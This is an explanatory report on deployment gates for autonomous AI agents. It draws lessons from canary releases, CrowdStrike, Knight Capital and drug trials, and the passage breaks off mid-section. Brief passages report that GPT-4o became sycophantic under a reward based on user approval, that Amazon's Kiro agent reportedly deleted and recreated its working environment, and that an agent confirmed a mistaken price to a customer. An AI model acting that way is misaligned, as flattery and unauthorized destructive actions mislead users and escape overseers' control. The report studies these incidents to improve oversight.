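# Process-Based and Observed-Behavior Gates for Deploying Autonomous Agents

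## What is a deployment gate, and how do the two kinds differ?

A deployment gate is a condition that an organization must meet before it puts an AI agent to use, offers the agent to more people or gives it more freedom. An autonomous agent, called simply an "agent" here, is an AI system that takes a series of actions through software tools or machines without a person choosing each step. A program that reads a complaint, looks up the order and refunds the customer is an agent, but a program that only drafts a reply for a clerk to send is not. The refund program's mistakes can affect someone's bank account before anyone checks them.

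A process gate opens when the agent has passed its tests and the people responsible for it have completed the required reviews and procedures. An observed-behavior gate opens based on a record of how the agent and its overseers have behaved in real use. Overseers are the people whose job is to approve, watch or stop the agent's actions. Software companies, drug regulators and the developers of the most advanced AI models all use some mixture of the two gates.

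*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) describes a fairly pure process gate. Before a coding agent can release a new feature to the live system, it must collect three digitally signed statements, from the automated test system, the code review and the security scan. Each statement carries the request's identifier and an expiry time, so the agent cannot reuse an old one for a new action. A central hub checks that all three statements are present, validly signed and unexpired before it applies the company's policy. None of the statements concerns how the agent's earlier releases turned out. An observed-behavior gate might instead let the agent release code unaided once its last two hundred releases had caused no outage.

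Many proposals fall between the two kinds of gate. *Soei* (2026) sets out five levels of autonomy for coding agents, from suggesting code that a person applies to merging and deploying it unattended. An agent reaches a level for a given class of task mainly by meeting the score threshold on a fixed set of test cases. It drops back automatically when repeat tests or evidence from live operation show that a measure has passed its limit, as might happen after an upgrade of the underlying model.

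### A refund agent and four kinds of evidence

A retailer might use an agent that pays refunds of up to $200 on its own and sends larger requests to a member of staff, who approves or refuses them. Such products are already on the market. PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) describes additions of this kind to Amazon Connect Customer, the customer-service product of Amazon's cloud business. If the retailer wants to raise the limit to $500, it can look at four kinds of evidence before it decides.

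| | Procedures and tests | Record in real use |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Written refund rules, results on test cases, a security review | Refunds paid wrongly or refused wrongly, complaints, frauds that got through |
| The overseers | Training, job descriptions, staffing levels, instructions on when to refuse | The share of wrong refunds reaching them that they stopped |

Procedures and tests for the agent are usually the quickest evidence to gather and the easiest to show an auditor. The retailer can run the agent on several hundred old requests with known correct answers, and add invented ones, such as a request in which a customer pastes in a fake message from the store manager.

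The agent's record in use takes longer to build, and its value depends on what the retailer chose to measure. For example, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, chief executive of the payments company Klarna, said in May 2025 that cost seemed to have weighed too heavily in how the company organized its AI customer service, and that the result was lower quality (Fortune, 2025). He now wanted to invest in human support. Experience changed the decision, but the agent would still have passed a gate that measured only cost per conversation.

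The overseers' row is easy to forget because a company with staff who approve large refunds may think it has already dealt with the risk. The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a study by an expert committee, treats the people around a system as components of it. If a system is safe only when people act in certain ways, the committee wrote, the evidence should include an estimate of how likely they are to do so. Its example was airline pilots, whose training and probability of error both belong in the analysis.

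Training records show that the refund staff have learned what a suspicious claim looks like, but not whether they open the attached receipt at the end of a shift with eighty requests waiting. Counting approvals doesn't show this either. If staff approve 99% of what the agent sends them, the agent may be nearly always right, or the staff may be approving requests without checking them. The retailer can tell which only if it knows of some errors independently, for instance by planting them in a seeded-error test.

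The overseers also need the power to stop a payment. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that a human gate controls nothing unless the person can change what the system does next. It also mentions scripts that "failed open", meaning that they let an action through when a component of the check was missing. The retailer can test for this fault before launch by switching off the approval service and submitting a $900 refund. If the money goes out, the check has failed open, whatever authority the job descriptions give the overseers. It is hard to say how common such faults are because, as the same work notes, the writing on accountability for agents consists largely of surveys, frameworks and position papers, with little measurement from live systems.

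### Why the line is not sharp

A test also observes behavior. When the retailer runs its agent on five hundred old complaints, it observes what the agent does, but the retailer chose the complaints and no money moved. The label "behavioral" can therefore mislead. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) proposes a readiness index for agents that includes a "behavioral" score alongside evidence on compliance, governance and the quality of the information the agent works from. That score comes from an evaluation, a test under conditions the tester sets, so it belongs to a process gate under the definitions used here.

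The two kinds of gate can also be confused because a procedure can produce observations of real use. In a canary release, for example, a company follows written steps, including a sign-off, to give a new version to a small share of users first and compare the results with the old version. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) includes a canary release in a sequence for agents that propose changes to themselves. A proposed change starts as a frozen candidate. If it passes the statistical and governance checks, it becomes "audit-passed" and runs as a canary with limits on its traffic, permissions or scope. The change becomes permanent only if the canary meets criteria fixed in advance. The extra stage is there because passing tests offline does not imply safe behavior under a live workload, or on tasks that the tests did not represent.

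It is more useful to ask where a gate's evidence comes from than which label it carries. This includes asking who picked the cases, whether the customers were real, and whether real money moved. A rule that the canary must run for two weeks is a process gate if the retailer checks only that two weeks have passed. It becomes an observed-behavior gate if the retailer must review the refunds paid during that time and stop if too many were wrong.

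The source of the evidence can change the answer substantially. *DEMM-Bench* (2026) cites a study by David Rein in which software project maintainers reviewed 296 code changes written by AI. The share they would have merged was about 24 percentage points below the automated scores on SWE-bench, a standard benchmark of software repair. This gap appeared even though the maintainers only reviewed the code, and nobody had to use or maintain it afterwards.

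Real use also produces combinations of circumstances that a tester would be unlikely to invent. Mitchell (2026), in *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer*, reports a case at Who Gives A Crap, which sells toilet paper by subscription. The company emailed a customer that the price would go from $66 for 48 rolls to $69.50 for 24, where the 24 was a typing error for 48. When the customer queried the increase, the company's AI agent confirmed it, and the company suspended the agent. A careful tester might well have included a question about a price increase, but would have needed unusual foresight to include one about an increase that the company itself had misstated.

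### Where the distinction comes from

Regulators faced a version of this choice long before AI agents existed. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they intervene. Technology-based rules require particular equipment or steps. Management-based rules require the firm to analyze its own hazards and plan for them. Performance-based rules set an outcome and let the firm choose the method. For the refund agent, a technology-based rule might require two-person approval above $200, a management-based rule might require a written analysis of how refunds could go wrong, and a performance-based rule might cap the share of refunds paid in error.

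These categories do not exactly match the two kinds of gate. Coglianese and Lazer count a requirement that a product pass a safety test as a performance standard, because the test result stands in for the outcome. A deployment gate that relies on such a test is still a process gate, because the evidence comes from conditions the tester set. Their account of when each sort of rule works does apply well to gates. Outcome rules suit regulators who can measure outcomes cheaply, and rules about means suit industries where firms are much alike and their technology is stable. Management rules are most attractive where neither condition holds.

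Their main case, food safety, shows how process evidence can weaken in practice. From the 1990s, American regulators required food processors to identify the points where contamination could enter, set limits at each and keep records. The Food and Drug Administration could inspect fish processors only once a year. In about half of those visits, the product line chosen for inspection was not running, so the inspector reviewed paperwork. The Department of Agriculture, which had inspectors in every meat and poultry plant, examined 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001 and found significant violations in 44.

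The rules may still have worked. *Salmonella* in meat and poultry fell by roughly 10% to 60%, depending on the product, after they took effect. This before-and-after comparison did not control for other causes, as Coglianese and Lazer point out, so it is limited evidence. But completed plans could not have shown any improvement, which was found only by sampling the meat. Coglianese and Lazer warn that firms without a motive to do better may "simply go through the motions". In the later *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash judged that such approaches deserve more use but are unlikely to be reliable enough to be society's main approach.

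The National Research Council study made a similar but sharper argument about software. Some certification schemes prescribed how developers should work and treated compliance as evidence that the product was dependable. The committee accepted that better process can lead to better software, but found the correlation too weak to count as evidence about a particular system. It also saw no scientific basis for the claim, implied by some schemes, that following their strictest processes would keep failures below one per billion hours. It still thought rigorous process was essential for preserving the chain of evidence. The refund agent's test results, for example, are worthless unless someone can show that the version now issuing refunds is the version that was tested.

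A system can also meet its specification and still fail because the specification was wrong. The committee's example was an Airbus that landed at Warsaw in heavy winds in 1993. Its software allowed reverse thrust only when both sets of landing gear were compressed, which the designers took as the sign that the aircraft was on the ground. The aircraft had landed but was aquaplaning, and reverse thrust came nine seconds late. The aircraft overran the runway. A refund agent could fail in the same way if its specification required it to pay every customer whose parcel the warehouse had marked as returned, and the warehouse scanner was faulty.

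The National Research Council did not advocate relying on observation alone, however. It thought that beta tests and limited releases rarely give high confidence, and that even several years of use by millions of people may leave many of a complex program's internal states unvisited. It also held that a modified system is a new system, whose evidence needs to be re-examined. If the retailer replaces the model inside its agent, last quarter's clean record is for a system the retailer no longer runs. The Council proposed a "dependability case", which is an explicit claim about what the system will do, backed by tests and by analysis of how it works inside.

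That remedy is hard to apply to an AI agent. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, agree that testing alone cannot justify very high confidence and that engineers must also understand the internal design. They consider this infeasible at present for systems built by machine learning, because developers arrive at the behavior by experiment and cannot follow the inner workings in detail. They would instead surround the AI with simpler components that engineers can verify, such as a payment program that refuses any refund above $200 without a valid approval. That program protects the retailer against one large wrong payment but not against a thousand small ones, for which the retailer can rely only on its tests and the agent's record in use.

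### What each kind of gate costs

A process gate can reveal a fault before anyone is exposed to harm. If a test shows that the agent pays anyone who claims to be the store manager, the retailer can fix the fault before any customer encounters it. An observed-behavior gate cannot do this, because its evidence is what has already happened to customers.

Suppose the agent wrongly pays one refund in every 2,000. A test on 500 typical requests will most likely show no errors, whereas 10,000 live refunds will produce about five. The live record is far more informative, but getting it means making those five wrong payments. A good tester would load the test with awkward requests instead of picking requests at random, which helps with failures that somebody has thought of.

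Whether it is acceptable to let an agent make mistakes while its record builds up depends on what the agent can do. A retailer can absorb five wrong refunds. But Coglianese and Lazer note that for problems such as accident prevention and food contamination, governments often have no clear measure of performance short of the disaster they want to prevent. In those cases, a gate that waits for a record may not get clear evidence of failure until the disaster happens. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* points out that restoring an earlier configuration does not undo irreversible effects outside the system, so agents with consequential powers also need controls on each transaction and procedures for remedying harm.

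Shadow mode and approval-gated mode both reduce the risk of testing an agent on real requests. In shadow mode, the agent decides on each request but pays out nothing, while staff handle the same requests as before and the retailer compares the two sets of decisions. No customer bears the agent's mistakes, but the retailer doesn't learn how people would respond to the agent's decisions, including fraudsters who would find out which stories work. In approval-gated mode, the agent acts only after a person approves each step. Customers' safety then depends largely on how attentive the approvers are, so the retailer needs evidence about its staff from the first day.

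## What has software release engineering learned about tests, approvals and gradual rollouts?

Release engineering is the work of moving changed software from the programmers who wrote it to the machines that run it. Companies that do this many times a day have repeatedly had to decide how much evidence they need to release a change. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's workbook on running large services, reports that most incidents at the company start with a release of new code or settings. It also describes how Google combines tests before a release with observation during it.

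### How a change reaches users

Suppose an online shop has rewritten the part of its website that looks up prices. A programmer submits the new code, and an automated system builds and tests it, for instance by checking that it returns the right price for a known product. A colleague then reads the change and approves it. These checks are process gates, and they stop many faults but not all, so the shop also needs a way to limit how many users the remaining faults reach.

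A canary release does this. The shop sends perhaps 5% of its traffic to the new version, called the canary, and keeps the rest on the old version, called the control. In Google's worked example, the new version fails on 20% of requests. At a shop with 100,000 requests an hour and an old version that fails once in a thousand requests, the first hour would look like this:

| | Requests | Failed | Failure rate |
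|---|---|---|---|
| Canary (new version) | 5,000 | 1,000 | 20% |
| Control (old version) | 95,000 | 95 | 0.1% |
| Whole service | 100,000 | 1,095 | 1.1% |

Splitting the failure rate by version makes the fault obvious, whereas the service-wide rate of 1.1% might look like a temporary problem. The shop then sends all its traffic back to the old version, which is called a rollback. If the two versions' failure rates had been close, the shop would have moved a larger share of traffic to the new version and compared again. Google suggests looking for obvious problems, such as crashes and failed requests, in the first small stage and leaving subtler measures for later stages with more traffic.

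The comparison can easily mislead. If the shop replaced the old version everywhere on a Monday and compared the results with the day before, it would be comparing weekday customers with weekend ones. If it ran a 30-minute canary but judged it by errors per hour, it might blame the new version for errors that happened before the canary began. A canary run at three in the morning won't reveal a fault that appears only under heavy load. Google also advises tracking no more than about a dozen measures. Noisy ones, such as processor use, raise false alarms, and staff who get too many of these start ignoring the canary or switch it off.

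The canary also has to last at least as long as one task. That is easy for a price lookup, but if an agent takes two days to reorganize a database, a one-hour canary will end before the agent finishes.

Finally, a canary is a relative test. Google's automatic comparison service, described in *Canary Analysis* (2018), checks whether the new version is meaningfully worse than the old one but does not check whether either is healthy. A refund agent that wrongly paid one claim in fifty would pass if its predecessor had done the same. Google's workbook therefore recommends also checking against fixed targets.

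### Error budgets

Those fixed targets are the basis of the error budget. If a team sets a reliability target of 99.9% successful requests for its service, its error budget is the remaining 0.1%, which can fail without missing the target. The shop with 100,000 requests an hour handles about 216 million in a 90-day quarter, so its budget is 216,000 failed requests.

The damage from a bad release is proportional to the traffic exposed to it. If the shop gives everyone the version that fails on 20% of requests, and takes an hour to notice and roll it back, 20,000 requests fail, or about 9% of the quarter's error budget. With a 5% canary and the same delay, 1,000 fail, which is less than half a percent of the budget.

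The error budget comes from *Site Reliability Engineering*, a book by the Google engineers who keep the company's services running. A passage from the book, excerpted under the title *We conceptualize risk as a continuum*, explains that teams usually reach an informal balance between testing and speed, but nobody can show that the balance is right. It may only reflect which engineers negotiate better. An error budget gives both sides the same number to look at. While some of the budget remains, the team may release quickly and take risks. When it runs out, the team holds back new features and works on reliability.

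In this report's terms, an error budget is an observed-behavior gate, because the team's freedom to release depends on how recent releases affected real users, regardless of how complete its paperwork is.

It works well for a price lookup because one failed lookup is about as bad as another. Other failures are harder to add up. Google says in a footnote that its calculation leaves out harms such as data leaks. If the new version showed a customer somebody else's address, the request would still count as a success because the server returned an answer. A retailer that wanted an error budget for its refund agent would first have to decide how many wrongly refused refunds are as bad as one large fraudulent payment, which it couldn't work out from traffic data.

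### CrowdStrike: a fault that every check passed

On July 19, 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted hospitals and airlines. Microsoft estimated that this was under 1% of all Windows machines, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. CrowdStrike published an unusually detailed explanation, *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

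CrowdStrike's sensor is a program that watches a computer for signs of attack. New versions of its code go through long internal testing and a Microsoft certification program. Between versions, CrowdStrike sends out small files of rules for recognizing attacks, so that it can respond to new threats quickly. The company regarded these files as configuration data instead of code.

In February 2024 CrowdStrike introduced a new type of rule with 21 fields, but the sensor's code mistakenly supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm at first because the early rules had a wildcard in field 21, which matches anything, so the sensor never looked up the missing value. On July 19 CrowdStrike sent out the first rule that required something specific in that field. The sensor read memory past the end of its list of 20 values and crashed. Because part of the sensor runs in the core of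 Windows, the whole computer crashed too.

CrowdStrike had tested the new type of rule with 12 automated test cases chosen to represent normal use, but the rules in all of them had a wildcard in field 21. It had also run a stress test, using a rule that matched any value. A separate program, the Content Validator, checked the July rule against the written definition of the rule type. The rule passed because both had 21 fields. Nobody loaded the rule into a sensor before sending it to customers.

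The gate that let this update through included observation as well as process checks. According to CrowdStrike's *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report*, the company relied on the tests from March, on its trust in the validator and on earlier successful releases of the same type of rule. All four of those releases, in March and April, had worked on customers' machines. But they had all left field 21 as a wildcard, so their success provided no evidence about the part that failed.

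A canary release would almost certainly have caught the fault, since an affected computer crashed the next time Windows sent the sensor a routine message of the relevant kind. CrowdStrike's testing of rule files did not include that step, and the company released the update without stages. It now sends each new rule to a canary group and then to successively larger groups. Engineers look at the data during a waiting period at each stage, and customers can choose when they receive the rule. CrowdStrike also fixed its process gates by adding tests that put a specific value in every field and a check that the number of inputs matches.

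Withdrawing the faulty file did not repair machines that were already crashing on every restart, and staff had to fix many of them by hand. About 99% of sensors were back online ten days after the release.

### Knight Capital: a rollback that made things worse

Knight Capital, an American broker that handled roughly a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, installed its software in stages and still lost more than $460 million. This account comes from the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) issued by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings and paid it a $12 million penalty.

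Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange program that would open on August 1, 2012. Starting on July 27, its technicians copied new code to a few of its eight order-routing servers each day, but one technician missed a server. That server still had an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg originally stopped sending orders to the market once it had filled the customer's order, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter that triggered this stop and did not retest the function.

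When the market opened on August 1, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth kept sending orders. In 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks from just 212 customer orders, or nearly 1,500 trades a second.

The staged installation gave no warning because the exchange's program had not opened yet, so the new code had received none of the orders it was written to process. Stages provide useful evidence only if the new version does real work in each one and somebody checks the results.

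Knight did get warnings that morning. From about 8:01, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not usually read them. After the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account that had a limit of $2 million. But the monitoring screen did not display the limits, and exceeding a limit did not stop any orders.

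The technology team then tried to roll back the release by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working, and incoming orders with the reused flag began to trigger Power Peg on those servers too. The previous version had been safe only while nobody was sending it that flag. Rolling back an agent could cause the same problem whenever its environment has changed since the old version last ran, for example because the new agent has reformatted the records that the old one reads.

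The SEC thought that a written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation could have prevented the whole event. Knight is therefore partly an argument for process gates, even very simple ones. It also shows the danger of relying on human oversight. At 1,500 trades a second, a person who needs ten minutes to understand the problem is far too slow, so Knight needed an automatic limit that cut the router off. The SEC noted that Knight had no control comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it.

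Knight's formal reviews missed all this. Staff had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive had signed a certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply with the market access rule. The wording was a drafting error, but the SEC treated it as a violation because having processes is different from having controls that meet the rule.

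### Does outside approval reduce failures?

A second technician would have helped Knight, but many organizations go much further and send changes to a change advisory board, a committee of people outside the team that wrote the code. The best-known evidence against this practice comes from DORA, a research group, now part of Google Cloud, that surveys people who build and run software. Its *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019) found that respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be "low performers" if their organization required approval from an outside board or a senior manager for significant changes. It found no evidence that more formal approval was associated with lower failure rates.

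The figure of 2.6 needs some care because two of the four measures DORA uses to sort organizations into performance groups concern speed: how often a team releases and how long a change takes to go live. A committee that meets every two weeks will slow both almost by definition. The other two measures are the share of changes that cause trouble and the time needed to restore service. DORA's finding of no link between approvals and lower failure rates is therefore more relevant to safety. DORA also found support for a possible mechanism, in which more approvals lead to larger, less frequent releases that fail more often.

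The survey's design limits what one can conclude from this. DORA recruited almost 1,000 respondents through mailing lists, social media and referrals, and it acknowledges that the sample probably leans toward organizations familiar with modern release methods. Its stated 3% margin of error would be right for a random sample, but this sample was not random. Respondents reported on their own organizations at a single point in time, so the data cannot show whether heavy approval or poor results came first. DORA observes that organizations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals. That habit would make heavy approval and poor results appear together even if the approvals did no harm.

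Better data comes from *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), for which the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's financial regulator, analyzed more than a million changes that a sample of financial firms made in 2019. About 1.6% of all changes caused an incident, compared with 3.8% of "major" changes, which usually get the most scrutiny. Advisory boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms the board rejected no changes all year.

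Boards may still be useful. Major changes are more complex, and might have failed even more often without review. Teams may also improve a proposal because they know a board will see it, which would raise the approval rate. The FCA found that firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year had proportionally fewer incidents, which points in the opposite direction from DORA's findings. Emergency changes, which skip some of the usual steps, caused new incidents only 1.5% of the time, but the FCA suspects that some of their failures were recorded as part of the incident they were meant to fix.

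Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports a third result, also correlational, that sending every change to a board, whatever its risk, was not associated with better availability or fewer failures. The three sources give little reason to believe that a distant committee catches many faults, but they don't show whether a board that reviewed only the riskiest changes would do better. None of them counted how many faulty changes the boards saw and stopped, which is the number needed to answer the question.

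DORA's *Streamlining change approval* suggests keeping review, with a colleague on the same team approving each change so that nobody controls a release alone, and leaving most other checks to automated tests and monitoring. DORA objects to approval boards partly because people so far from the work may not understand what a change will do. The FCA's findings fit this advice reasonably well, since firms that made smaller and more frequent releases had fewer incidents.

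### When users prefer the worse version

Small releases and fast feedback from live use work only if the feedback measures the right thing. OpenAI ran into trouble with GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, because its feedback measured the wrong thing.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and supported impulsive plans. OpenAI began rolling back the update on April 28.

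In the explanation it published that May, OpenAI said that its offline evaluations of the release had generally looked good. It had also run what was in effect a canary, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The people who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific evaluation for sycophancy. OpenAI decided to launch on the basis of the positive evaluations and user test, a decision it later called wrong.

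One likely cause was the training. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and thought this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. People often like being agreed with, so if a model is trained on their approval and then judged by it, flattery will improve both the training score and the test result.

A bigger or longer comparison of the same kind would not have helped, because it would have measured the users' preference more precisely, and that preference was the problem. The retailer with the refund agent could make the same mistake by judging a canary on customer satisfaction, since customers will be happy with an agent that pays every claim. OpenAI's most useful evidence was the discomfort of a few experienced testers, but it had no rule that let such a concern hold up a release. It later said it would block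 launches over concerns about behavior even when the quantitative results looked good.

### Agents as the ones making changes

Agents increasingly write and release software, so companies are relying on canaries. Dauginis and Chen, in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, write that CloudKitchens sends over 80% of its service releases through a canary. They had not seen code quality fall as AI wrote more of the code, which they credit to careful human inspection. They expect companies to want a less laborious method if AI keeps writing more of the code.

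In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, was involved in a 13-hour interruption at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, in December 2025. According to the report, engineers had let the agent make changes, and it deleted and recreated the environment it was working on. Amazon replied that the cause was human error in setting access permissions, that the incident had nothing to do with AI as such, and that it affected only a tool for viewing costs in one region. Amazon also said it had since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

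Both accounts can be true, since an agent may choose a destructive step and badly set permissions may let it carry that step out. Either way, a canary on the agent's code would be little use if the agent could also delete an environment directly, so the gate has to cover the action itself. Amazon's remedy was close to what DORA recommends, which is a check by a colleague instead of a committee.

AWS's *Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment* advises customers to follow the standard release pattern with one extra stage. Before an agent goes live, the customer measures how often it completes tasks, picks the right tool and makes things up, and blocks the release if a score misses its threshold. AWS suggests setting the thresholds at the agent's current level and tightening them as its record improves. The release then goes through a canary stage, with automatic rollback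 if there are problems. AWS also tells customers to practice by triggering a rollback deliberately, because an untested procedure may not work when they need it. Knight's staff had no written guidance when they attempted their rollback.

A survey by the technology publication VentureBeat appeared to show a sharp drop in companies' willingness to let AI agents make production changes on automated evaluations alone. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that the share that already allowed some unreviewed changes, or were building toward allowing them within a year, fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August. Both figures exclude organizations that don't use autonomous agents. In August, only 32% already allowed unreviewed changes, and only for specific low-risk agents or tasks.

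The fall is weak evidence that companies changed their minds. VentureBeat surveyed separate groups of self-selected readers and panel members rather than following the same companies from month to month. About 118 of the 140 August respondents worked at organizations with autonomous agents, and even a random sample of 118 would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The August group also included more people with the final say over AI purchases. Plumb notes that the share fell among those people too, from 88% to 61%. That makes their greater number a less likely explanation for the fall, but other differences between the groups could still explain it.

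Two other figures suggest that the groups did differ. Use of OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month, which would be unusually fast for corporate software. In VentureBeat's June survey of 157 enterprises, reprinted in Machine Learning Times' *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), about two-thirds allowed unreviewed changes or were building toward them. That figure may have a different base, but a move from about 67% to 75% to 56% in three months seems more likely to reflect different samples than changes in policy.

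Another result depends less on comparing June with August. Among August respondents whose organizations test agents before release, 61% said that at least one agent or AI feature had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers within the past year. In June, half said so. Passing an internal evaluation and then failing in use is therefore a common experience among the companies that answered, but these figures are not failure rates, because a company with a hundred successful agents and one that failed would also answer yes.

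### What canaries miss

A canary release works best for a fault like CrowdStrike's, which appears within minutes on most of the affected machines and which any monitoring system will detect. Agents can cause harm that doesn't fit this pattern.

A canary release can't reveal harm that its metrics don't capture. If the retailer's canary tracks only response times and failed requests, an agent that quickly and smoothly pays the wrong people will look excellent. A short canary can also miss rare faults, because they may not occur while it runs. A longer one is more likely to catch those faults, but it still won't detect unmeasured harm.

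The old and new versions can also deteriorate together. InfoQ's *AI in Production* (2026), a report on a panel of practitioners, lists drift among the main problems with agents in live use. Drift is a gradual shift in the meaning of words, data or customers' requests away from what the system was built to handle, and it can lead to serious errors. If fraudsters invent a new story that fools both versions of the refund agent, the canary will be no worse than the control. The two versions may also affect each other. In Google's example, a user's first request goes to the canary and the second to the control. The canary's answer changes what the user asks next, and therefore how the control behaves. Agents make this more likely because they write to shared records. If the new refund agent mistakenly marks an account as trustworthy, the old one may pay that customer's next claim, and the error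 will count against the old version.

Rollback cannot undo effects outside the software. Knight could switch off its router, but it still owned billions of dollars of unwanted shares. If an action is irreversible, even a 5% canary may be too large. Google similarly warns that testing a billing system with made-up traffic could charge real customers' credit cards.

Slow harm is probably the hardest to deal with. Companies that release daily can't run each canary for a week, because the next version is due before the week ends. A coding agent might pass every canary for a year while leaving behind code that its human colleagues understand a little less each month. By the time the harm is visible, the company may have no untouched code left for comparison, since the agent will have worked on every part of the system.

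## What do clinical trials catch, and what appears only after approval?

Drug regulators have long dealt with harm that is slow, rare or easy to mistake for something else. Their main tool is the clinical trial, a study that gives people a treatment under a written plan and records what happens to them. A large trial usually keeps a comparison group that does not get the new treatment. A software company loses its comparison group once an agent has worked on all of its code. Still, many dangers of new drugs become known only after doctors start prescribing them.

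### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A company first tests a promising compound on cells and animals. In the United States, it then sends the results and its plan for the first human trial to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has 30 days to object before any volunteer receives a dose. Testing in people normally has three phases. The typical numbers of participants given below come from the FDA's online guide *The Drug Development Process*.

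| Stage | Main question | People exposed | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal work | Is the drug safe enough to try in people, and at what dose? | None | The company, or the FDA before human trials begin |
| Phase 1 | What dose can people tolerate? | 20 to 100, often healthy volunteers | The company, an ethics committee or the FDA |
| Phase 2 | Does it seem to work, and what are the common side effects? | Up to several hundred patients | The same |
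| Phase 3 | Does it do more good than a placebo or the existing treatment, and at what cost in side effects? | 300 to 3,000 patients | The same, often on the advice of an independent monitoring board |
| After approval | What happens in ordinary use? | Several thousand in formal studies, and sometimes millions of patients | The company, or the FDA, which can also require warnings |

According to the FDA's guide, about 70% of drugs move from Phase 1 to Phase 2, a third of those reach Phase 3, and 25% to 30% of those get past it. So of 100 drugs that enter human trials, about six complete them successfully. All 100 had looked good enough in animals to try in people. Companies drop some of the rest for lack of money or interest, but the figures still suggest that success in the laboratory is weak evidence of success in patients.

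### A plan written before the results

A clinical trial is partly a process gate and partly an observed-behavior gate. The investigators observe what happens to real patients, but they also choose who takes part and write a protocol in advance that says what they will measure, for how long, and what result will count as success. Without a protocol, a company could measure twenty outcomes and report whichever one improved. If the outcomes were unrelated and each had the usual 5% chance of a false alarm, a useless drug would have about a 64% chance of appearing to affect at least one of them.

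The control group shows what would have happened without the drug. Investigators assign patients to the drug or the placebo at random, so the two groups should differ only by chance at the start. Where possible, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug, because knowing could change what patients report and how doctors treat them.

Because of this secrecy, the drug might be killing people without any of their doctors being able to tell. Large trials therefore often have a monitoring board, a committee of doctors and statisticians with no stake in the drug, who look at each group's results at intervals. The board can recommend stopping the trial if the drug is clearly harmful, or so clearly beneficial that it would be wrong to keep giving people a placebo. In most trials, the sponsor (the company or agency running the trial) does not have to follow the board's advice.

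Checking a trial's results repeatedly makes a false positive more likely. If a board checked the results five times and applied the usual 5% threshold each time, a useless drug would have about a 14% chance of crossing it at least once. Boards therefore ask for much stronger evidence of benefit at an early look than at the final one. An engineer who watches a canary release and widens it as soon as the new version looks better makes the mistake these rules are meant to prevent.

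### TGN1412: a safe dose in the wrong species

On March 13, 2006, doctors at a research unit in Northwick Park Hospital in London gave the drug TGN1412 to people for the first time. The German company TeGenero had designed it to activate T cells, which are part of the immune system, and hoped it would treat leukemia and rheumatoid arthritis. Monkeys had tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The volunteers received 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, one five-hundredth of that dose.

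*Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody TGN1412* (Suntharalingam et al., 2006) describes a trial in which six healthy men received the drug and two received a placebo. Within 90 minutes, all six men given the drug had a severe immune reaction. Within 16 hours, they were critically ill, with lung and kidney damage. All six survived, but two needed intensive organ support for 8 and 16 days.

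British regulators, who had authorized the trial, found no manufacturing or dosing error that could explain the reaction. Eastwood and colleagues (2010) later traced it to a difference between species. TGN1412 attaches to a molecule called CD28, which a type of memory T cell carries on its surface in people but not in the monkeys TeGenero used. Even a much larger dose might therefore have looked safe in the monkeys. The monkey tests never exercised the mechanism behind the reaction, just as CrowdStrike's tests never exercised the code that failed because the test rules all had a wildcard in the crucial field.

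The trial revealed a dangerous reaction to the drug, as it was meant to, but it injured six people when it could have injured one. The doctors started the infusions about ten minutes apart, so the eighth began roughly 70 minutes after the first. The reaction took about an hour to appear, which left almost no time to learn from the first man. An expert group set up by the British government recommended giving a new drug of this sort to one person first and waiting. It also recommended basing the first dose on the smallest amount likely to have any effect in people, not only on the largest amount that animals could tolerate.

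The same drug was later tested again under another name. Tabares and colleagues (2014) reported that a study in healthy volunteers started at a thousandth of the London dose and raised it gradually, and the reaction did not recur. The stages in the first trial had been too large and too close together for this drug.

### CAST: the measurement improved and more patients died

People who have had a heart attack often have extra heartbeats, and those who have many are more likely to die suddenly. By the late 1980s, doctors were giving such patients drugs that suppressed the extra beats, reasonably believing that this would save lives. They were using heart rhythm as a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome that matters, in this case survival.

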